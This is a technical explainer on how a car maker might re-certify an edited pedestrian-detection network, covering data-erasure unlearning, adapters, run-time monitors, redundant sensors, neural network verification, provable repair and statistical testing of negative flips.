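| Tests of lane and sign reading | Yes, if the compiled model gives identical outputs for both |
| Tests of code, memory and timing | Yes, if the edited head keeps its structure and number format |
| Tests of a monitor that spots unfamiliar images using the shared layers | Partly. It raises the same alarms, but they may not match the edited head's weaknesses |
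| Tests of pedestrian accuracy and confidence | No |
| Track tests of emergency braking | No, because the brakes respond to the edited outputs |
| Tests of functions that combine heads, such as steering round a person within a lane | No |
| The argument that the training data covered dusk | No, if it relied on the deleted images |

The maker should check the first row on the compiled model. In Valot and colleagues' experiments, eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format reproduced the trained network's output exactly on the test data. The ninth did not, because the compiler had combined multiplications and additions into single instructions that round differently. If the maker rebuilds the car's software with new compiler settings, the lane outputs could change slightly even with the same lane weights.

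Under EASA's concept paper, all the objectives for training and implementing a model still apply to transfer learning, even though engineers usually freeze the network's early layers and retrain the final ones for a new task. But an unedited lane head still performs its old task, so a maker could reasonably argue for keeping the head's test results.

An edit confined to one head can't fully unlearn the 2,000 winter images, because the shared layers also learned from them and freezing those layers preserves that influence. The maker could edit the shared layers too, but would then have to retest lanes and signs. Edits that keep more of the old evidence valid are therefore likely to remove less of the images' influence.

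### Detachable adapters

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that adjusts a layer's output while the original weights stay in place. It makes a repair or steering edit easy to undo, because removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. If engineers merge the adapter into the original weights to save time, subtracting it later may not restore those weights exactly, because of rounding. For example, in a format with three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996.

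An adapter stores the change separately from the original weights, but the effects still spread to every later layer. It is also a poor way to unlearn personal data, because the original weights remain in the car and anyone who removes the adapter gets back the model that the maker was supposed to erase.

The reverse arrangement is more promising, though, like SISA, it must be planned before training. The maker would train the main network only on data it is sure it can keep, then train a separate adapter on each batch of recordings it might have to delete. To delete a batch, it would discard that batch's adapter. If the adapters were trained independently, none of the remaining weights would have been trained on the deleted data.

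The maker could test versions with adapters removed before the original approval. With ten adapters, there are ten versions with one missing and 45 with two missing, which may be manageable. Testing every combination would mean 1,024 versions.

### Monitors, backups and redundant sensors

Another approach is to leave the network unrestricted and limit the harm it can do. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, calls this run-time assurance. A monitor checks whether a complex function is keeping the aircraft within safe limits. If it isn't, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. Most of what must be proven then concerns the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, none of which change when the network is edited.

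The safety of the whole system can still change. Suppose a backup fails once in every 10,000 times the car needs it. If the car needs the backup once per 1,000 kilometres with the original network but once per 200 kilometres with the edited one, the combined system goes from failing once per 10 million kilometres to once per 2 million. The backup's own test results remain valid, but the maker must measure again how often the car needs it.

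Run-time assurance suits control better than perception. A monitor can easily calculate whether an aircraft is about to leave its permitted area, but it needs another source of information about the road to detect that a camera has missed a pedestrian.

A backup may also depend on the network in a less obvious way. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets as a design solution for certifying neural networks. Damour and colleagues described one for aircraft collision avoidance in 2021. A compact network replaces most of a large lookup table, and the aircraft keeps the parts that cover situations where engineers couldn't show that the network matched the table closely enough. Editing the network may change which situations those are, so engineers would have to repeat the comparison and perhaps store other parts of the table.

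For a car, the most useful backup is probably a different kind of sensor. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the standard's recommendations grow with the level of risk. At the second-highest level, the only highly recommended way of handling errors in the software's design is graceful degradation, where the system continues with reduced functions. At the highest level, independent parallel redundancy is also required.

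Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 100 and a radar misses one in 50. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in 5,000 encounters. If an edit doubles the camera's misses, the rate of joint misses rises to once in 2,500. A few hundred braking tests would almost certainly not reveal the difference, so the maker also needs to test the camera model separately.

Radar doesn't need daylight, so it should help with dark coats at dusk. A second camera network would help much less if it had learned from the same 2,000 images. The maker would have to edit both networks for the same reason, perhaps with the same tool, and both might become worse at detecting the same people.

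### Rolling back restores the deleted influence

Redundancy matters more for unlearning because the maker may not be allowed to undo a bad edit by going back to the old version, as Airbus did with the A320 software. Restoring the old detector would also restore the influence of the deleted images.

The deadline for erasure makes this worse. CNIL's three-month limit for complex requests might give the maker time to run both models side by side before deleting the old one. But if the maker releases the edited detector in June, it may not discover a weakness with dark coats at dusk until November, after the deadline for deleting the old model has passed.

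The maker could instead return to a version trained before the winter drives, if one is still approved and works with the car's hardware. That version would lack any corrections made since. A safer option is to begin full retraining on the remaining data as soon as the request arrives, and use the edited model only until the retrained one passes its tests. This costs more, but the maker gets a replacement that never learned from the images.

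In an emergency, a maker might argue that its duty to keep cars safe justifies restoring the old weights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an exception to erasure when a legal obligation requires the processing. It is uncertain whether this would cover a rollback, especially if the maker could restrict or switch off the function instead.

### Deleting data can remove part of the approval record

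The approval record may contain the same images, because EASA expects applicants to archive their data sets and keep their results reproducible. FAA engineers similarly check that the supplier can regenerate the parameter data file from archived material, and they typically watch the supplier do it.

How much this conflicts with deletion depends on where regeneration starts. Valot and colleagues extract their parameter file from a saved copy of the trained network. If the authority accepts that copy as the starting point, the maker can regenerate the edited model's file without the deleted images. If the authority expects the maker to repeat the training, the maker can't do that for the original model once the images are deleted.

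The maker probably put some pictures from the same winter drives into its test set, and it may have had no lawful basis for filming the people in those either. Deleting them would remove some of the best evidence of performance at dusk when the maker needs it to compare the original and edited models. The original model's scores on those pictures would still be on file, but nobody could test the edited model on them.

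The maker can limit the damage if, before deleting the old model, it films a lawful replacement set at dusk, runs the old model on it and stores the outputs. It can then compare the edited model with those outputs at any time. Records of how many deleted images showed each condition would also help an assessor judge what the training data has lost. The stored outputs and counts should contain no personal data about the people in the deleted images, though the maker would have to confirm this.

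Crash investigations are a separate reason to keep the old model. If a car crashed the day before the update, investigators may need the exact weights it was using. The GDPR's exception for legal claims might allow the maker to keep a sealed copy for that purpose, but it wouldn't allow the maker to use that copy in cars again.

### A new model, or evidence graded by effect?

Because of these difficulties, some experts treat any edited network as a new model. The draft aviation standard for machine learning supports this view. SAE International and EUROCAE define a machine-learning constituent as one or more models, together with the data processing they need, and treat it as a single entity for assurance, so there is no smaller unit whose evidence could remain valid on its own. Dmitriev and colleagues give a technical reason, that nobody can map individual weight values to the functions the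 network performs.

The opposing view is that the evidence required after a change should depend on what the change can affect. Valot and colleagues' design follows this principle because new weights leave the evidence for the code intact. EASA's guidance on reusing approved models also varies the required evidence with the type of change. If a maker moves a model to a new processor, it can take credit for the earlier work on data and training but must renew the implementation evidence. If it updates its training software, it can keep most of the data evidence but must meet the training and implementation objectives again.

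EASA's guidance has categories for a new installation, a new application, new development tools and a new processor, but none for edited weights. It opens with a note that modifying previously developed models "is not warranted", which could mean either that edits are forbidden or only that the guidance doesn't discuss them.

By analogy, a repair or steering edit is closest to a change of development tools. The function and the operating conditions stay the same, but the weights and the method that produced them change. Unlearning also changes the training data, so the maker would have to renew the evidence about the data too. EASA has not endorsed this reading.

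The two views differ little in practice. Once the maker has automated the process, rerunning recorded images through an edited detector takes little work, so the maker can treat the detector as new and repeat all those tests. Track tests, code verification and the approval of other functions are more expensive. Grading the edit by its effect could save a lot of work on these, provided that the maker can show where the effects stop. For lanes and signs, identical outputs from an untouched head would show this. For pedestrians, the maker needs either a proof that covers the edited weights or enough new tests.

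## Can a proof of safety be reused, or built into the edit?

Testing an edited pedestrian detector checks it only on the test images, while a proof can cover every image in a defined set, including images nobody has recorded. Researchers can reuse part of such a proof after the weights are edited, and they can calculate some edits so that each comes with its own proof. So far these methods mostly work on networks much smaller than a car's pedestrian detector, and on properties simpler than "detects pedestrians".

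### What a network verifier proves

A network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the set gives an acceptable output, or to find a counterexample. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all versions of one photograph in which no pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than 1%. The output is acceptable if the correct class keeps the highest score.

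The difficulty comes from the rule that replaces negative values with zero. It gives each unit two states, on (the value passes through) and off (the output is zero). If every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and the problem is easy. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Most modern verifiers use branch-and-bound to avoid checking them all. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) explains the method in detail. A small network can show the idea. It has one input x, two units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.2 when x lies between −1 and 1.

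1. **Bound.** The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property.
2. **Branch.** The verifier splits the problem according to whether the first unit is on or off. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is below 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1.

Both halves stay below 1.2, so the proof is complete after three bounding steps, one for the whole range and one for each half. In a larger network, the verifier builds a tree of splits by dividing each part it can't yet prove, until it has proved every part, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

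The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. One might want to prove, for example, that a network never advises a turn towards the other aircraft when it is within a certain distance. The first verification of ten such properties took between seconds and days per case, and some cases never finished. By 2025, the annual verification competition limited each case to 116 seconds (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

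### Reusing the plan of an old proof

After an edit, a maker could rerun the verifier from scratch. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool that starts from the old proof's tree instead.

Suppose an edit raises the weight on h₁ in the small network, so that y = 1.1h₁ + h₂. IVAN's approach would skip the whole range, which the verifier had to split last time, and start with the two halves. Their bounds are now 1.1 and 1, so the property still holds, and the proof takes two steps instead of three. If the edit had raised the weight to 1.3, the first half would have a bound of 1.3, and x = 1 would be a real counterexample. The verifier reuses the old proof's way of dividing the problem but checks every part again with the new weights, so a badly chosen tree slows the verifier but can't produce a false proof.

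IVAN also removes splits that contributed little to the old proof and prioritises those that helped. In the best case, this reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the run time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for classifiers of digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. The largest network tested had 9,508 units.

The edits in those tests rounded the weights to 16 or 8 bits. Ugare and colleagues also tried random changes to every weight. The table shows IVAN's speedup over a fresh proof, so a figure below 1 means that reusing the tree made verification slower.

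| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Noisy fine-tuning and other unlearning methods that change every weight could easily fall in the right-hand columns. A steering edit to a single layer looks more promising, but Ugare and colleagues tested neither kind of edit.

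Other parts of an old proof can't be reused at all after an edit. Elsaleh and colleagues speed up verification by up to 1.9 times by recording combinations of unit states that the verifier has found impossible. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ can never both be on. But if an edit changes the second unit to max(0, −x + 0.1), both are on whenever x is between 0 and 0.1, and a verifier that relied on the old record could miss a violation there. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore allow reuse only between questions about the same network. The method could still save a maker time after an edit, because the maker would have many related questions to ask about the new weights.

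### Bounding the difference between the old and new models

To prove a property of the new model, someone must first write it down. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that it is easier to specify that a new network should behave like an old one. Engineers could use an approved pedestrian detector as the specification for its edited version, without having to define a pedestrian mathematically.

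Verifying the two models separately gives only a loose bound on how much their outputs differ. In the small network, the old output lies between 0 and 1, and the new output, with the weight of 1.1, lies between 0 and 1.1. From these ranges alone, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1.1. But for any given x, the new output exceeds the old one by 0.1h₁, which is at most 0.1.

Differential verification finds a tighter bound by processing both networks together and bounding their difference at every layer. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced the idea. It could prove two identical networks equivalent in a single pass, which existing tools could not do. Later that year, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened the bounds, mainly for use on networks compressed for small devices.

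Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, improved on both. They removed some weights from ACAS Xu networks and digit classifiers, retrained some of the pruned networks, and tried to prove that the outputs had changed by no more than a set amount. VeryDiff proved 150 cases for ACAS Xu and 352 for the digit classifiers, compared with 121 and 175 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On the digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many cases when it tracked the difference between the original and pruned networks as when it didn't.

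Similar scores don't guarantee the same decision. If the old model scores "pedestrian" at 2.00 and "background" at 1.99, a tiny shift can reverse them. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference didn't help to prove that two models always choose the same class, and they argue that this limit applies to every differential method. They therefore proved a weaker property, that the models agree whenever the old one's confidence is at least δ. A confidence of δ implies that the top score leads every other by at least

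ln(δ / (1 − δ))

At 90% confidence, the lead is about 2.2, which allows some movement. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN, the European physics laboratory, VeryDiff proved 77 cases of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

For a car maker, such a proof would rule out negative flips on every input it covers where the old model was confident. It would leave out the least certain detections, which probably include people in dark coats at dusk. It also needs an exception for anything the edit is supposed to change, since a repaired model that agreed with the old one everywhere would still have the fault.

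Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) refine the splitting step in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. They compare one network's outputs for two similar inputs, and split on the difference between corresponding units instead of on the units themselves. On 817 problems, some with German traffic signs, this solved more than splitting on single units did. The same idea might help compare an old network with a new one, but they did not try it.

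### A bound that engineers can calculate by hand

When an edit changes one layer's weights by ΔW, engineers can bound its effect without a verifier by using the spectral norm of ΔW, the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch any input. If the spectral norm is 0.01, the layer's input never has a length above 10, and the later layers amplify a change by at most 5, then the edit moves the model's output by a distance of at most 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5.

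- The edited layer's output moves by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.
- The model's list of class scores moves by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, measured as the length of the change.
- The gap between two scores changes most when the whole movement falls on those two, in opposite directions. Each then moves by 0.5/√2, or about 0.354, and the gap changes by about 0.71.

Any input whose top score leads the next by more than 0.71 therefore keeps its class. By Teuber and colleagues' formula, that includes every input on which the old model was at least 67% confident. In general, for a layer input h and later layers that amplify by at most L,

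change in gap ≤ √2 × L × (‖ΔW‖ ‖h‖ + ‖Δb‖)

where Δb is any change to the bias. A constant steering vector of length 0.1 would give the same limit of 0.71.

L is usually the weak point. A simple way to get a safe value for L is to multiply the maximum factors by which the later layers can stretch their inputs. With ten later layers that each stretch by at most 2, L is 1,024 and the gap could in theory change by up to 145, a bound that is correct but too large to be useful. The size of the edit matters just as much. The rank-one edit in the earlier two-by-two example has a spectral norm of 1, which is 100 times the figure used here.

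Engineers can run both models on a recorded image and see what changed, so the bound is useful only for images that haven't been recorded. For those, the limit on the layer's input has to hold for everything the camera might encounter, so engineers can't use the largest value from their test set as the limit.

The bound is tightest for edits to the last layer, where L is 1 and the gap in the example changes by at most 0.14. Ugare and colleagues prove a related result for reusing proof trees. Suppose the requirement is about the gap between two scores, the inputs to the last layer have length at most 10, and the old proof met the requirement with a margin of m. The same tree is then enough for the new model if the last layer changes by no more than m/(√2 × 10). They measure the change by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is never smaller than the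 spectral norm. A margin of 0.14 allows a change of about 0.01, which matches the hand calculation. For unlearning, though, a last-layer edit may only hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Proving a property for a whole range of weights

A verifier can prove that a band of weight values is safe, much like the tested band for the autopilot gain. Unlike separate tests of each setting, the proof covers every combination of values within the band.

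*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool that includes a method for this, called ModelStar. ModelStar treats each weight in a layer as a range and calculates every output that weights in those ranges could produce. The test used 100 images and a digit classifier with five hidden layers. Each weight in one layer could move by 0.2% of the layer's weight range, which is about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. ModelStar proved that 69 of the images would keep a safe classification, while an earlier method proved this for 13. The other 31 images may also be safe, because the calculation overestimates how much the weight changes can affect the output.

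This band is narrow. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, 0.2% of the range is 0.004, so an edit that moved one weight from 0.10 to 0.15 would be far outside it. ModelStar also slows down considerably when wide layers or several layers vary at once. For now, it suits rounding and very small corrections better than edits that must change the model's behavior.

Certified continual learning first finds a safe region of weights, then keeps every update inside it. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a region in which every setting of the weights provably meets a specification. If an update lands outside the region, they move it to the nearest point inside. In the small network with y = ah₁ + bh₂, the output stays at or below 1.2 as long as neither a nor b exceeds 1.2, so an update to a = 1.3 would become a = 1.2.

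This proof doesn't depend on how engineers calculated the update, so in principle it could cover unlearning, steering and repair. An authority could approve the region once, and the maker would then only have to show that each new set of weights lies inside it, which is quick to check. But moving the weights back into the region may undo part of the edit. In unlearning, this could restore some of the forget set's influence, because the region surrounds the old weights, which the forget set helped to shape. The maker would therefore have to test for forgetting after this step.

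### Repairs that come with a proof

Provable repair takes a list of inputs with their required outputs and calculates new weights that are guaranteed to produce those outputs. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives two examples of models that need it. SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only 18% of a collection of unusually difficult ones. A digit classifier's accuracy drops from 96.5% to 20% when the images are foggy. Fine-tuning on the failures might help, but it isn't guaranteed to correct them, and the model may start to misclassify inputs it used to get right.

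Exact repair is hard because a weight in such a network affects both how strongly a unit responds and which inputs turn it on. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. The first keeps the old weights and determines which units are on, while the second contains the edit and calculates the values. The output then changes in proportion to any edit within one layer, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the smallest edit to that layer that meets every requirement. Their tool, PRDNN, can also repair the network's behaviour on infinite sets of inputs, such as every image on the line from a clear digit to its foggy version.

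For a maker of certified equipment, the drawback is that this requires a new kind of network. The car's computer would have to run the edited layer and all later ones twice, which means new code and new checks of timing and memory. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, which avoids the second copy. It changes the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and later ones, and adds conditions that fix which units are on for the listed inputs. Tao and colleagues report that APRNN is faster than PRDNN, carries over better to similar inputs, and works on large image classifiers such as ResNet152.

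The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, as one of their own examples shows. A network with three hidden units should give an output between −0.1 and 0.1 when its input is −1.5 or −0.5, but it gives 0.25 and −0.25. The repair changes one weight from −1 to −0.4 and the final bias from −0.5 to −0.2. The outputs become 0.1 and −0.1, as required. But the final bias applies to every input, so the output also rises by 0.3 for every input of zero or more. For inputs of 2 and above, it goes from 0.5 to 0.8. If the rest of the system reacted to any output above 0.6, it would now react to all of those inputs.

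An engineer who knew about the limit of 0.6 could add it to the list. In this example, lowering one more weight from 0.5 to 0.4 keeps the output at or below 0.6 for all inputs of zero or more, without changing the outputs for the two repaired inputs. A repair can therefore protect old behaviour as well as correct faults, but only the behaviour that someone put on the list.

Listing a few points from a range isn't enough either. Another of Tao and colleagues' small networks gives about 0.35 for an input of 1.5 and 0.40 for 3, but 0.53 for 2. With a limit of 0.4, the network would pass at both ends of the range but fail at 2. APRNN and PRDNN can both repair whole ranges, a stronger guarantee that is worth asking for when the inputs are speeds or distances.

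Tao and colleagues measure the damage a repair does elsewhere by its drawdown, the drop in accuracy on a set of other inputs. Like any average, drawdown can hide negative flips. PRDNN's "smallest edit" can still cause them, because it minimizes the change in the weights, not in the model's decisions.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The verification competition gives the best overview of what is possible. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now use much the same approach, combining branch-and-bound with fast bounding on graphics processors. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026, so the rankings may have changed.

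| Task | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is safe for whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A small photograph keeps its class if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of full brightness |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays stable, or changes in the right direction, as sensor readings vary |
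| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | A sign keeps its class under limited pixel changes |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | A photograph keeps its class when between one and all 150,528 of its pixel values vary |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. Even in a huge network, verification is far easier when only one pixel of a photograph can vary than when all of them can. The task designers also simplified several models so that the tools had a chance of verifying them. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test images correctly.

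The task closest to pedestrian detection uses YOLOv2, an object detector. The task's designers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. The tools try to prove that at least one box still reports the object with enough confidence after any small change to the pixels. This is a sensible property for a braking system because it rules out a missed object, though not false alarms. A production detector works with far larger images, and these results give no sign that a verifier could handle an entire one.

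A maker might have more success verifying only the edited part. If engineers froze the shared layers and edited a small pedestrian-detection head, a verifier could compare the old and new heads over a range of values from the frozen layers. The proof would hold for that range, but the engineers would still have to show that real images at dusk produce values within it.

### Which properties can engineers write down?

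The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write a safety rule directly in terms of them. A camera image consists of pixel values, and no formula describes all the images that show a person in a dark coat at dusk. Most proofs for image models cover only small changes to one existing photograph.

Even changes with a physical meaning have to be tiny. One competition task tests whether a classifier that recognises objects in a room gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. The examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a car's camera moves when somebody closes a door.

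A generator network offers a partial solution. For one competition task, researchers trained a network to draw the view of a vehicle ahead from the distance and four values that vary the surroundings. They joined it to the network that estimates the distance from the picture, making a single network with five inputs. The verifier can then try to prove that the estimated distance matches the true one across a range of inputs. Another task uses the same method for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, with its position and heading relative to the centre line in place of the distance.

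Proofs of this kind cover a more useful set of images, but only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a dark coat at dusk, the proof doesn't cover images of one. If the car maker had trained the generator on the same 2,000 winter images, it might have to remove their influence from the generator too and repeat the proofs.

For models that process camera images, comparing the edited model with the old one is therefore more practical than proving that either is safe. Engineers still have to specify a set of images, but they don't have to define the right answer. The comparison's usefulness depends on how good the old model was, because the edited model inherits any mistake the old one made with confidence.

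### The proof and the deployed model may differ

Most of these methods assume exact numbers, but the car's computer rounds them. Tumlin and colleagues can account for the rounding of stored weights in a proof by giving each weight a small range, but ModelStar doesn't yet model the whole-number arithmetic that many embedded chips use.

The competition's organisers had the same problem. Some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues calculated a second set of results that allowed an error of one millionth, which swapped fifth and sixth place.

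The verifiers make mistakes. In the main results, three of the seven tools gave 62 answers between them that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from one tool. α,β-CROWN gave none. An authority would need a reason to trust the tool a maker used. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output their proofs, which a simpler program could then check.

Engineers can allow for rounding in the hand-calculated bound. Suppose rounding on the car's computer can shift any class score by up to 0.05. The gap between two scores can then change by up to 0.1 in the old compiled model and by another 0.1 in the new one, so the lead that guarantees an unchanged class, measured on the old compiled model, rises from 0.71 to 0.91. The maker has to justify the 0.05 for its own chip and compiler, and check it again if either changes.

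## How much testing does an edited model need before release?

No existing proof covers a whole production detector, so most of the evidence for an edited one has to come from tests. The number of tests the maker needs depends on the rate of new errors it can accept and on how much of the old model's record still applies to the edited model. Testing should start by comparing the old and edited models on the same recordings.

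### Testing both models on the same inputs

Suppose the car maker has 10,000 recorded frames, each showing one pedestrian. The old detector misses 500 of them. The edited detector finds 120 of those 500 but misses 40 that the old one found, so it misses 420 in all. Accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.8%, but someone who looked only at accuracy wouldn't know about the 40 new misses.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call the 40 cases negative flips and the 120 positive flips. The negative flip rate is

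NFR = (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all inputs)

which is 0.4% here. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative one, or 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 percentage points.

Flips are common even between models that should be equivalent. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were new errors, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%. Full retraining, the surest way to make a model forget data, could therefore cause more negative flips than an edit that starts from the old weights.

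Training can reduce the negative flip rate. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, penalises the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old model got right. On ImageNet, this cut the rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate barely changed. Giving those images more weight in ordinary training achieved much less, and on a second dataset it made negative flips more frequent. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach, which requires the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed maximum, then trains on a relaxed version of that problem.

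Engineers could add a penalty like this to an unlearning run. But the penalty trains the edited model to copy the old one, which learned from the forget set, so they would have to test afterward whether the edited model had forgotten that data.

Testing both models on the same frames also makes the comparison more precise. With separate sets of 10,000 frames, the gain of 0.8 points would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. With shared frames, the margin is about 0.25 points, because the 9,840 frames on which the models were both right or both wrong no longer add noise.

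*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on self-modifying AI agents, gives an exact bound for pass/fail tests of this kind. If d is the share of inputs whose result changed and q is the share of those changes that were improvements, the average gain is (2q − 1)d. In the example, the gain is (2 × 0.75 − 1) × 1.6% = 0.8%. Using a cautious lower limit for each quantity gives 97.5% confidence that the edited detector is better by at least about 0.4 percentage points.

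This result would be the same if all 40 newly missed people were wheelchair users. A maker therefore needs a separate limit on negative flips. Finding 40 in 10,000 shows only that the true rate is below about 0.52%, with 95% confidence. The maker also needs to break down the flips by condition. If 500 of the frames were filmed at dusk and 30 of the 40 flips are among them, the edited model newly misses 6% of people at dusk.

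An edited model can also stay correct on an input but become more likely to fail when that input is slightly disturbed. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls such losses robustness negative flips. The maker could look for them by repeating the comparison on frames with small added disturbances, such as noise or glare.

### What a test without failures proves

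Suppose instead that the maker finds no negative flips at all. If each frame has the same probability p of a flip, and the frames are independent, the chance of seeing none in n frames is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 100,000 frames without a flip, the flip rate could still be 3 in 100,000. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so that rate would mean about one flip every 18 minutes.

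A single flipped frame rarely does harm, because the detector processes another frame a thirtieth of a second later. The danger is that it misses the same person for so long that the car brakes too late. Detectors tend to fail this way because consecutive frames are so similar. Someone in a dark coat against a dark hedge looks almost the same in the next frame, so a model that misses them once will probably miss them again.

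Successive frames are therefore not independent tests. The 100,000 frames amount to 56 minutes of driving, which might include 200 encounters with pedestrians. If all the frames in an encounter succeed or fail together, the maker has effectively run 200 independent tests. The bound is then 3/200, or 1.5%, about one encounter in 67.

Counting encounters may not be enough either, because every encounter in a drive can be easy. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor should have in a driving monitor after a long run without failures. Confidence keeps growing with the length of the run if outcomes are independent, but if each outcome can depend on the previous one, worst-case confidence grows at first and then declines towards zero. This is because persistently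 easy conditions can also produce a very long run of successes. For example, ten thousand more encounters on sunny afternoons would provide little evidence of how the monitor performs at dusk.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers bounds for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. The maker can also reduce dependence between tests by recording on many routes and days, and by counting each drive, not each frame, as one test when it calculates its margins.

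Salako and Muhammad's main warning is that even a method designed to be cautious can give dangerously optimistic results if the log records that a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. A car maker's test log should therefore record which kind of error occurred, along with the model version and the conditions.

### How many encounters at dusk?

In the example of the 2,000 winter images, the maker most needs to know how the edited detector handles people in dark coats at dusk. Suppose it allows the detector to newly miss at most one such person in 1,000. By the rule above, it needs about 3,000 independent encounters with no negative flips. A test car that meets 20 such people during an hour of dusk each day would take 150 days to collect them, and ten cars would take 15 days.

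A good model can easily fail this test. If its true flip rate is one in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, it still has a 26% chance of at least one flip in 3,000 encounters. Allowing a few flips in a longer test makes such failures rarer without weakening the claim.

| Negative flips allowed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 (95% confidence) | Chance that a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
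|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 99.9% |

The maker has to choose a row before the test begins. If it plans for no flips, sees one and then extends the test to 4,700 encounters, it has given itself a second chance to pass, so its real confidence is below 95%.

Each additional condition needs its own test encounters. With ten conditions tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 40% if the tests are independent. Keeping the overall chance at 5% takes about 5,300 encounters in each condition without a flip, or 53,000 in total. That is a lot of work but feasible with recorded images, and not feasible with braking tests on a track.

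### Why mileage can't approve an edit

The best-known figure in the debate on automated driving comes from the same arithmetic. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, started from the 2013 death rate for human drivers, which was about 1.1 per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles). A driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. *Certified Control* (2021) compared the 275 million miles with the 20 million Waymo had then driven.

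By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its analysis found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. This is strong evidence that the fleet has been safer than human drivers. But it doesn't meet Kalra and Paddock's test, even though Waymo has driven almost the distance they calculated. Their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate finding on fatal crashes.

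More importantly for an edited model, the 271.3 million miles were driven using many software versions. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them would leave too few for each version. It relies on a separate review before release to decide whether a new version is safe.

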